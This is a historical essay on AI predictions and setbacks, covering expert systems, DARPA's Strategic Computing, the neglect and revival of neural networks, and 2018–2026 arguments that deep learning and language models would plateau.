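The LISP machine companies were among the first to suffer. They sold specialised processors in small numbers, while makers of ordinary workstations, such as Sun, used mass-produced chips that became faster every year. By 1987 these cheaper machines ran LISP well enough for most buyers. LISP Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Some users were also moving away from LISP itself. In 1980 XCON took about 15 minutes of computer time per order, and DEC wanted less than two. McDermott's colleagues replaced the LISP software that ran XCON's rules with a version in a conventional language, expecting to cut the time to about a minute and a half.

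Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and DEC changed around half of them every year as its products changed. Adding a rule was easier than predicting its effects. When two rules applied and one used all the other's facts plus some more, the program ran the more specific one. A new rule could therefore stop an old one from working in some situations, and whoever added it had to know which. Most pairs of rules never interacted, but maintainers had to find the ones that did, and the number of possible pairs grew from about 115,000 with 480 rules to about 19 million with 6,200.

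Haigh takes his figure of 59 maintenance staff at DEC from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 article by the company's own team. Even at a generous $150,000 each, they would have cost DEC under $9 million a year, far less than the savings it claimed, so XCON may well have remained a good investment. But most companies had no problem worth $40 million to solve, and they found they had to hire scarce AI specialists to use a product meant to replace scarce experts. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and start-ups but became something ordinary companies learned to use.

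Businesspeople were slow to notice the problems with expert systems. In 1983, consultants told most organisations to limit themselves to small experiments, but in 1987 the same consultants were calling expert systems a major step forward.

DARPA's driverless vehicle started well, following about a kilometre of road near Denver in just under 18 minutes in May 1985. But its vision program could mistake shadows, tracked-in dirt and low sunlight on the pavement for the edge of the road. Engineers replaced their first road-finding method because it failed outdoors. The second worked only on flat ground, the third failed on curves, and the fourth ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Roland and Shiman write that frequent public demonstrations also left the contractor, Martin Marietta, little time to test researchers' ideas. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987.

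That year Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician and computer scientist, took over DARPA's computing office. He thought expert systems were little more than clever programming, and he cut AI funding sharply in favour of areas he thought were about to advance quickly. In Roland and Shiman's account, which Haigh quotes, DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance computing. Federal budget cuts contributed to the retreat. The pilot's assistant lasted longer. In a 1988 demonstration it took three hours to do half an hour's work. This was on schedule, but the Air Force never put the assistant into service.

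Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 turned out to be a fairly good description of the years around it:

| The scenario of 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles fail to roll | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and moved money out of AI, but speech recognition met its targets |
| The Fifth Generation fails, and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project ran until 1992 and built its machines, but found few users; the government went on funding computing |
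| Every start-up fails | Many closed or merged; some survived by selling other software |
| Large companies lose interest | Many closed their AI groups; DEC kept its systems |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Money became scarce in the United States, but South Korean funding rose |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did; a company employee at the panel said his group was already dropping the term "AI" |

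### Hand-written rules and machine intelligence

The case against hand-written rules held up well. Cyc was its fairest test because Lenat had estimated how much work the project would take. An essay on neonvagabond.xyz puts the total at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, for some 30 million assertions. (Haigh gives more than $500 million, which may include the rest of the consortium's work.) Lenat's estimate of the labour was about right, but Cyc never began to acquire further knowledge by itself. Haigh suggests that a single consistent body of everyday knowledge may be impossible to build.

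The commercial collapse made the technology look less useful than it was. Rule-based programs survived in narrow, stable subjects, and companies still use them to configure products and check transactions. The Good Science Project notes that people would now call such programs software. The National Research Council traces important features of later programming languages, including Java, to LISP.

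It also made AI as a whole look less promising, though that conclusion was not justified. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had used Strategic Computing money to build a test van, Navlab, because they found the Denver vehicle hard to use for research. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau showed that a small neural network could steer the van after learning from examples of road images and the correct steering directions, so nobody had to write a separate method for each kind of road. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature. This explains the failures better than a permanent limit does, since the same goals became more practical with faster computers and programs that learned from examples. Even Schank, the panel's best forecaster, was too pessimistic about the long run. He said in 1984 that he might not achieve in fifty years what he had once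 hoped to do in ten. He worked on getting computers to understand language, and within forty years language models could discuss a story sensibly.

Dreyfus mainly criticized programs that manipulate explicit facts and rules. His 1972 book allowed that a machine made of parts sufficiently like a person's might be intelligent, although people often remember him as claiming that no machine ever could be. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and Stuart Dreyfus welcomed the revival of neural networks and argued that AI researchers had rejected them too early.

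They nevertheless doubted that networks would succeed, and suggested that they might just be getting a deserved chance to fail. Any set of examples allows many generalisations, and the brothers thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had a similar brain structure, a body and human needs. Language models are strong evidence against this, because they have no bodies and still usually interpret a sentence as a person would. Perhaps they learn from human writing much of what the Dreyfuses thought only a body could provide. The brothers were right that a network's generalisations can differ from ours in unexpected ways, as in KataGo's defeats by slow encirclement.

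## The second rejection of neural networks, 1995–2012

Backpropagation revived neural networks in 1986, and Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting. By the end of the decade, most machine-learning researchers had dropped them. Researchers moved one by one to techniques they found easier to use and analyse, and reviewers came to reject papers about neural networks. No committee condemned the method this time, and no agency cancelled a programme.

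### Doubts about training

Backpropagation changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the weights are a position in a landscape and the error is the height there, the method moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's main defenders, recall that people commonly believed it would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a valley much higher than the lowest one. Marvin Minsky had raised the same objection in the early 1970s, and nobody could disprove it.

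The error signal also shrinks as it passes back through the layers. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies it by a connection's weight and by the slope of the unit's response curve, o(1 − o), which is never more than 0.25. If every weight on a path is 1, a signal that crosses ten layers shrinks to at most 0.25^10 of its original size, or about a millionth, so the first layers hardly learn.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. His later paper, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, explained why the obvious remedies fail. Larger weights push units towards 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero. Larger steps strengthen every signal equally, so the distant ones remain relatively weak.

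The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in as input, so that a sequence of 100 steps acts like 100 layers. In one test Hochreiter reports, a network had to store the first symbol of a sequence in order to predict the last. A standard method succeeded in up to 78 per cent of runs with a gap of four steps, after about a million training sequences, but failed in every run with a gap of ten steps, even after five million. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), Bengio, Simard and Frasconi attributed such failures to a trade-off, in which the conditions that let a network hold information reliably for a long time also make it hard to train.

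Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy called long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997. Its storage units add new information to their old value, so each step back multiplies the error signal by 1 instead of by a fraction. LSTM learned to bridge a gap of 100 steps in every run after about 5,000 training sequences, and a gap of 1,000 steps in a harder version of the test. But most researchers were leaving neural networks at the time.

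A different worry was that large networks would memorise their examples. A model with more adjustable numbers than data points can fit the data perfectly, accidents included, and learn nothing that applies to new cases. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had developed a general theory of this in the Soviet Union. Let *h* be the largest number of examples that a machine could fit whatever labels they carried, and *m* the number of training examples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error rate on new examples exceeds the rate on the training examples by at most about

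√(h/m)

If *h* is 100 and *m* is 10,000, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. For neural networks, *h* is typically at least as large as the number of weights. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network with 9,760 adjustable weights on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from American postcodes. The formula's upper limit on this network's error rate is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, but the network got 5 per cent of new digits wrong.

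LeCun's network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. It could therefore detect a stroke wherever it appeared, and had far fewer weights to learn than connections. This helps to explain its success, but the theory's worst case did not account for how well a design suited its task. David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro had found a similar gap between theory and practice in experiments on simple functions, reported in *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* In some experiments the error fell exponentially with the number of examples, far faster than the bound required, though in others it fell no faster than the bound. The bound was correct, but people could easily mistake the lack of a guarantee for a prediction of failure.

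Weak testing of new methods gave outsiders further reason to doubt the field. Prechelt (1996) examined 190 articles about neural network learning methods from 1993 and 1994. In 29 per cent, the researchers had not tried their method on any realistic problem, and a third of the articles contained no numerical comparison with an existing method.

### Support vector machines

The support vector machine, the strongest rival to neural networks, came from LeCun's own department at Bell Laboratories. Vapnik joined the department around 1990, and by 1995 he had developed the method with colleagues including Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Corinna Cortes.

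When many straight lines could separate two classes of points on a sheet of paper, a support vector machine chooses the one with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. If no straight line works, it adds features calculated from the original inputs. For example, a single layer cannot compute exclusive-or from the inputs x1 and x2 alone, but with their product as a third input it can compute x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on and 0 otherwise.

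A 400-pixel image has 80,200 such products of pixels, counting each pixel times itself. The machine never has to calculate them individually, because it classifies a new case x by comparing it with the training examples:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

Here y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example x_i, and K measures how similar the example is to the new case. The weights α_i are zero except for the examples that determine the boundary, called "support vectors". The term b is a constant. If K multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, adds up the results and squares the total, the answer is the same as if the program had used all 80,200 products.

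Finding the widest gap is an optimisation problem with only one minimum, so training the machine on the same data with the same settings always gives the same result. Vapnik could also use the width of the gap to bound the error, however many features there were. A machine with 80,200 features and a few thousand examples could evidently avoid memorising them, so the number of adjustable parameters was not a reliable test of whether a machine would memorise its data. This should have weakened the case against large neural networks.

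Support vector machines also worked well in practice. Geoffrey Hinton, in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, says that they required less expertise and gave repeatable results. In a podcast interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he recalls that easier methods "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems". Trained on a standard set of 60,000 digits, the best support vector machine of 2002 got 0.56 per cent of new digits wrong. A convolutional network lowered the error rate to 0.4 per cent the next year, but this gave researchers little reason to switch.

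The main weakness of support vector machines was that they learned only one layer of weights. Hinton describes them as a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, because their features are fixed in advance. For photographs, people had to design good features by hand, which took skill, and by the 2000s computer-vision researchers had become very good at it.

### The bets of 1995

In March 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who ran the department, signed two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as the witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would also win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik's second bet was that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

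Each man lost the bet he had proposed. There was no such theory in 2000, and engineers were still using neural networks in 2005. Banks used them to read cheques, and card companies used them to detect fraud. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt at Microsoft, recommended convolutional networks and the largest possible training set. Vapnik was closer to the truth about researchers, most of whom had stopped using neural networks.

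### Rejected papers and the Canadian programme

LeCun also stopped working on neural networks, though AT&T's break-up in 1996 was a major reason. He told Tom Mitchell, on the podcast *Machine Learning*, that his group lost its link to the engineers who sold the cheque readers. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where he says nobody knew what such a network was. He worked on image compression for about five years and returned to neural networks in 2002.

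By then it was hard to publish on the subject. In the podcast interview that Deep Dojo quotes, Yoshua Bengio, who worked in Montreal, says he had to "twist [his] students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared rejection. LeCun says that in 2007 the organisers of NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, refused to host a workshop on what he and his colleagues had begun to call deep learning. The group held an unofficial one nearby, and hundreds came. Around 2011 he submitted a paper to the leading computer-vision conference about a network that labelled every pixel in a photograph. He says the network matched the best results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest competitor, but all three reviewers were very negative. One reviewer asked why anyone would have a network learn features that they could build in by hand.

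The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) paid for the unofficial workshop. According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others had proposed a programme on neural computation in 2004, and Hinton led it for ten years. The programme cost about $10 million over that time, roughly a hundredth of what DARPA had spent on Strategic Computing. The money mostly kept a scattered group in contact and gave its members reviewers and audiences who understood the work.

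The group's first notable result, in 2006, was a way to prepare a deep network for backpropagation. Each layer first learned, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. This "pre-training" gave the weights sensible starting values. In 2009 Hinton and two students took the approach to Microsoft. Haigh recounts that within months they matched a speech recogniser the company had worked on for more than a decade. By 2012 Android phones were using deep networks to recognise speech.

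These stories come from people who won the argument and have reason to remember their critics as closed-minded, but accounts from the other side give them some support. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who describes himself as one of the sceptics, repeats in Communications of the ACM an inside joke of the period that the words "neural networks" in a title made NIPS less likely to accept a paper. In a programming book published by Packt, the author recalls telling a meeting in mid-2012 that neural networks had "gone the way of the dinosaur", and that no one disagreed.

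Neural network researchers' explanation of why the field rejected their work is less reliable than their anecdotes about it. LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks "really worked very well" and that people dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light. But in the earlier podcast interview that Deep Dojo quotes, he says that convolutional networks did much worse than conventional methods on the computer-vision datasets of the time, which had a few thousand examples. Both statements can be true, because networks did well on digits but poorly on photographs. A vision researcher who ignored them in 2005 was therefore following the evidence as well as fashion.

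In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber disputes the claim that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. His group in Switzerland had used them to win a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, making half as many errors as people did. Schmidhuber had his own claim to credit, but the contest result does show that the revival was under way before its most famous success.

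### ImageNet, 2012

Malik had told Hinton that computer-vision researchers would only believe results on the real-world datasets they used. The hardest of these was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group had built from photographs on the internet. In its annual competition, programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses for each new image. It counted as an error if none of the five was right.

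In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent. The next best entry, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's figure came from averaging several networks, but a single network still had an error rate of only about 18 per cent.

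Several things had changed since 1995:

- **Data.** ImageNet was more than a hundred times larger than the photograph collections that most vision researchers had used. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that most of Li's colleagues thought it absurdly large.
- **Graphics processors.** Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, and they do many simple calculations at once. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that made them usable for other work. Krizhevsky trained the network on two of them in five to six days.
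- **Training techniques.** Units used the function max(z, 0), whose slope is exactly 1 for every positive input, so signals faded less. To discourage memorising, the program switched off half the units in some layers at random at each step, and trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

Malik was at the workshop in Florence where Krizhevsky presented the result. He remembers that everyone was impressed, but that people asked whether the success would extend to other tasks, whether other groups could repeat it, and whether the training would reliably find a good minimum. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to check. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and others had adapted the network to locate objects in images, which was clear evidence that the success extended to other tasks. LeCun jokes that the main vision conference accepted no papers that used neural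 networks in 2012 and only papers that used them by 2014.

### Which objections were right

Few people clearly stated the most accurate objection, which was that the networks that would work well took too much computation to train. Hinton estimates that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. At a thousandth of the speed, AlexNet's training would have taken about 16 years. There is also good independent evidence that speed mattered. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group used a graphics processor to train large, ordinary networks on the old set of digits with plain backpropagation. They distorted the images to create extra examples, and misclassified only 0.35 per cent of new digits.

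Vanishing gradients were a real obstacle that researchers overcame. Besides adopting the new units, they learned to choose starting weights that kept signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added shortcuts that carried signals past groups of layers. They trained a network of 152 layers and reduced the ImageNet error to 3.6 per cent. The defenders of neural networks had also misjudged what was holding the networks back. Hinton's circle had worked for years on pre-training, which turned out to be necessary only for small datasets.

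For large networks, the fear of local minima was mostly mistaken. A flat point on the error surface is a minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction. If, as a crude approximation, each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, a quarter of the flat points are minima in a network with two weights. With 100 weights, the share is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30, and almost all the others are saddle points, which have a way down. Real error surfaces are not so random, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues found a similar pattern in small trained networks, where flat points with a high error tended to have many ways down. LeCun and colleagues add that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, wherever training starts.

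Theorists have since proved that gradient descent can fit every training example if a network is wide enough, though the proofs assume networks far wider than any in use. They have also found small networks in which gradient descent gets stuck. The objection was therefore more reasonable for the networks people could train in 1995 than for the larger ones that replaced them.

### Memorising and still generalising

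The fear that neural networks would memorise their training data was partly right. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 photographs in ten categories and gave each one a random label. An ordinary convolutional network learned all the random labels, but got only about 10 per cent of new images right, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but it got about 86 per cent of new ones right, even without the usual precautions against memorising. Because such networks can memorise random labels, the √(h/m) bound cannot explain why they do well on new images when the labels are true.

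Part of the answer is that adding weights does not always increase error. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that as a model grows, its error on new cases often falls, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent. Textbooks had described only the first fall and the rise, which they explained as the model starting to fit noise.

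Linear regression gives a simple case that one can calculate exactly. With *n* examples, *p* independent, normally distributed inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected error due to noise is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

For 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, this gives:

| Inputs | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
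| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

When the number of inputs equals the number of examples, only one set of weights fits the data, and those weights usually have to be extreme to pass through every noisy point. With more inputs, many sets fit, and the formula assumes the method finds the one with the smallest weights. In linear regression, gradient descent finds that set automatically if the weights start at zero. But a large model still misses part of the true pattern. If the pattern depends equally on all 1,000 inputs, 100 examples recover only about a tenth of it. Extra size therefore helps only when the kind of solution the method finds suits the data.

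Physicists had seen such a peak in simple networks around 1990, but few machine-learning researchers noticed. A researcher in 1995 who tried larger and larger networks could have seen the error rise towards the peak and run out of computing power before it fell, which would have seemed to confirm the textbook.

More than 25 years after Jackel's deadline, theorists can meet his conditions only in part, and researchers still disagree about how much of this remains a mystery. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that double descent and harmless memorisation are not unique to neural networks, and that older theory can explain them by considering which solutions a model tends towards instead of how many it could represent. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues used this kind of theory to calculate meaningful bounds on the performance of language models with up to 70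 billion weights, though only for compressed versions of them. Such bounds are calculated after training and are much looser than the observed performance. It is less clear why gradient descent finds features that carry over so well to new tasks, or how to predict what a network will learn from its design and data.

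## Claims that deep learning would stop improving, 2018–2026

In the five years after AlexNet, deep learning took over image and speech recognition and much of machine translation, and companies spent billions of dollars on it. When people then predicted a limit, deep learning already had paying customers and many wealthy backers, unlike the methods that James Lighthill, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had doubted.

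### Marcus and the wall

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He opened by quoting François Chollet, then a Google researcher, who had said in December 2017 that progress in vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory".

Marcus listed ten concerns. Several rested on the claim that networks handle cases between their training examples well and cases outside them badly. He had tested this in 1997 on one of the simplest possible tasks, repeating a number. The networks were trained on even numbers in binary and learned to copy them, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example showed that the last digit could be 1. People rarely have this trouble. They can use the word "schmister" as soon as they are told it means a sister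 over 10 and under 21.

He also thought deep learning was not suited to common-sense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He advised keeping it as "one tool among many" and adding others, and warned that another AI winter might follow if driverless cars and similar products disappointed investors.

By December 2026 the winter had not come, and language models could answer such questions and use a made-up word after one definition. They had learned mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary, unlabeled text. Marcus had considered a similar method, predicting the next frame of a video, and judged it useful but insufficient. Some of his other concerns still apply. Nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches an answer, and training one still takes far more text than a child ever hears.

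Marcus made a bolder claim four years later, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His target was scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more data, more computation and more adjustable parameters. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error *L* falls smoothly as the computation *C* used in training rises, roughly as

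L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that scaling "laws" were observations that might stop holding. He saw signs that larger models were no longer improving much at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Given a prompt about someone who had added a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, OpenAI's GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." A program of hand-written symbols and rules had just beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one in a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack.

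OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after Marcus's essay and GPT-4 a year after it. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 had scored 44. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with human-like ability across most tasks. That claim is more defensible than the essay's other suggestion, that diminishing returns might already have arrived. He wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns".

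### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who had defended neural networks through their worst years, became one of the best-known critics of language models. His argument looks like a proof. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and chooses each in light of those before it. Suppose every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

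P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no errors is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises that chance to 61 per cent, but making the answer ten times as long brings it back to 0.7 per cent. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded that autoregressive language models were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

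The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the argument: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledges the second in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), where he calls independence "a very strong assumption".

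The third assumption does most of the work. Suppose a model still goes wrong at 1 per cent of steps, but whenever it is off course it has a 20 per cent chance at each step of noticing and correcting the mistake. After many steps, the chance that it is on course settles at

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95 per cent

and stays there however long the answer gets. A reader's comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same point about models that write out their reasoning. They can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

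The assumption of a constant error rate also fails, sometimes in LeCun's favour. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without working anything out first, even the best of one group fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, so errors made further errors more likely, which is worse than the formula assumes. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness.

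Sinha and colleagues also turned the formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,900. The second improvement in accuracy is a tenth the size of the first, but each makes the possible task ten times longer. On a test made of short questions, the same improvements would look like progress slowing to a stop.

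LeCun also objected that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. He expected systems that could plan and reason within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. Such systems did arrive in that time, but they still produced one token after another, and spent more computation on hard questions by writing more tokens. He had also listed mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for, and by 2026 both were among their main uses. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025.

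### Smaller gains from larger training runs

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that scaling was producing smaller improvements at AI laboratories. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

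These reports were largely accurate. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 got 37 per cent of the answers right on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 9 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. The extra scale had helped, but o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, got 87 per cent.

The difference was reasoning training, which OpenAI had introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. A model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, writing out its working each time, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to try an approach, test it and start again if it fails. The slowdown that the newspapers had described was real, but it affected only one way of using computation, and the companies were moving to another at the time.

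A survey published in March 2025 seemed to show that most researchers expected a limit. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose 1984 conference hosted the "Dark Ages" panel, asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Of those who answered, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 60 per cent also expected that at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would be symbolic. According to The Decoder, the sample was 475 people, of whom 67 per cent worked in universities and 53 per cent in North America.

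Far fewer people may have answered the AGI question than took the survey, because respondents chose which of the 17 themes in AAAI (2025) to answer questions about. Only 31 per cent chose the theme on robots and other embodied systems, and its chairman warned readers about the bias from this self-selection.

The wording of the survey question is a bigger problem than the sample. Someone who doubts that current approaches will reach AGI may still expect them to improve for years. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reasoning training, which was a few months old when the panel was at work. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described the result as being about adding computing power and data to current models, a narrower claim than the one in the question. The survey is decent evidence that academics doubted a particular route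 to AGI. People often cited it as evidence that academics expected a plateau, which it does little to show.

Similar opinions were common inside the industry. The programmer Jeremy Howard said "everybody I think pretty much agrees" that the language models of the time were not a path to superintelligence, and he included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2023).

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users found simple mistakes and missed the model it replaced. A fault in the software that chose between its fast and slow modes made it look worse on the first day. Within a week, the New Yorker ran an article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

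GPT-5's test results were mixed. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, was about an hour and a half. In the running-total test, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. On Chollet's puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, however, GPT-5 scored 10 per cent, behind xAI's Grok 4. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If so, the disappointing launch was hardly a test of scaling.

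### Apple's puzzles

The most discussed plateau claim of 2025 came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
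- **Checker Jumping.** Swap *n* red and *n* blue pieces along a line by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks, but reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight. They mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

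Two further results seemed more damning. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Performance also did not improve when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

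This resembles Lighthill's argument, since exponential growth defeats a program that does well on small cases. But what grows is different. Lighthill was worried about the number of possibilities a program must search, and the Tower of Hanoi needs no search. On every other move, the solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that leaves it alone. Only the length of the solution explodes, which makes the puzzle a test of LeCun's formula. If each move has a fixed chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is:

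| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves required. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong would therefore appear to collapse at about eight disks, even if its reasoning were no worse there than at five.

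A constant error rate per move cannot explain everything Apple found. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve, although following the method is no harder at that stage. The models failed at River Crossing far too early for small errors to have accumulated. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger versions of that puzzle were rare on the web and so had rarely appeared in the models' training data.

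*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, appeared within days as a reply. Its decisive point was that River Crossing with a boat for three has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked the models as failing these impossible cases. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and some models stopped early with a note that they were avoiding an overlong answer. But he conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

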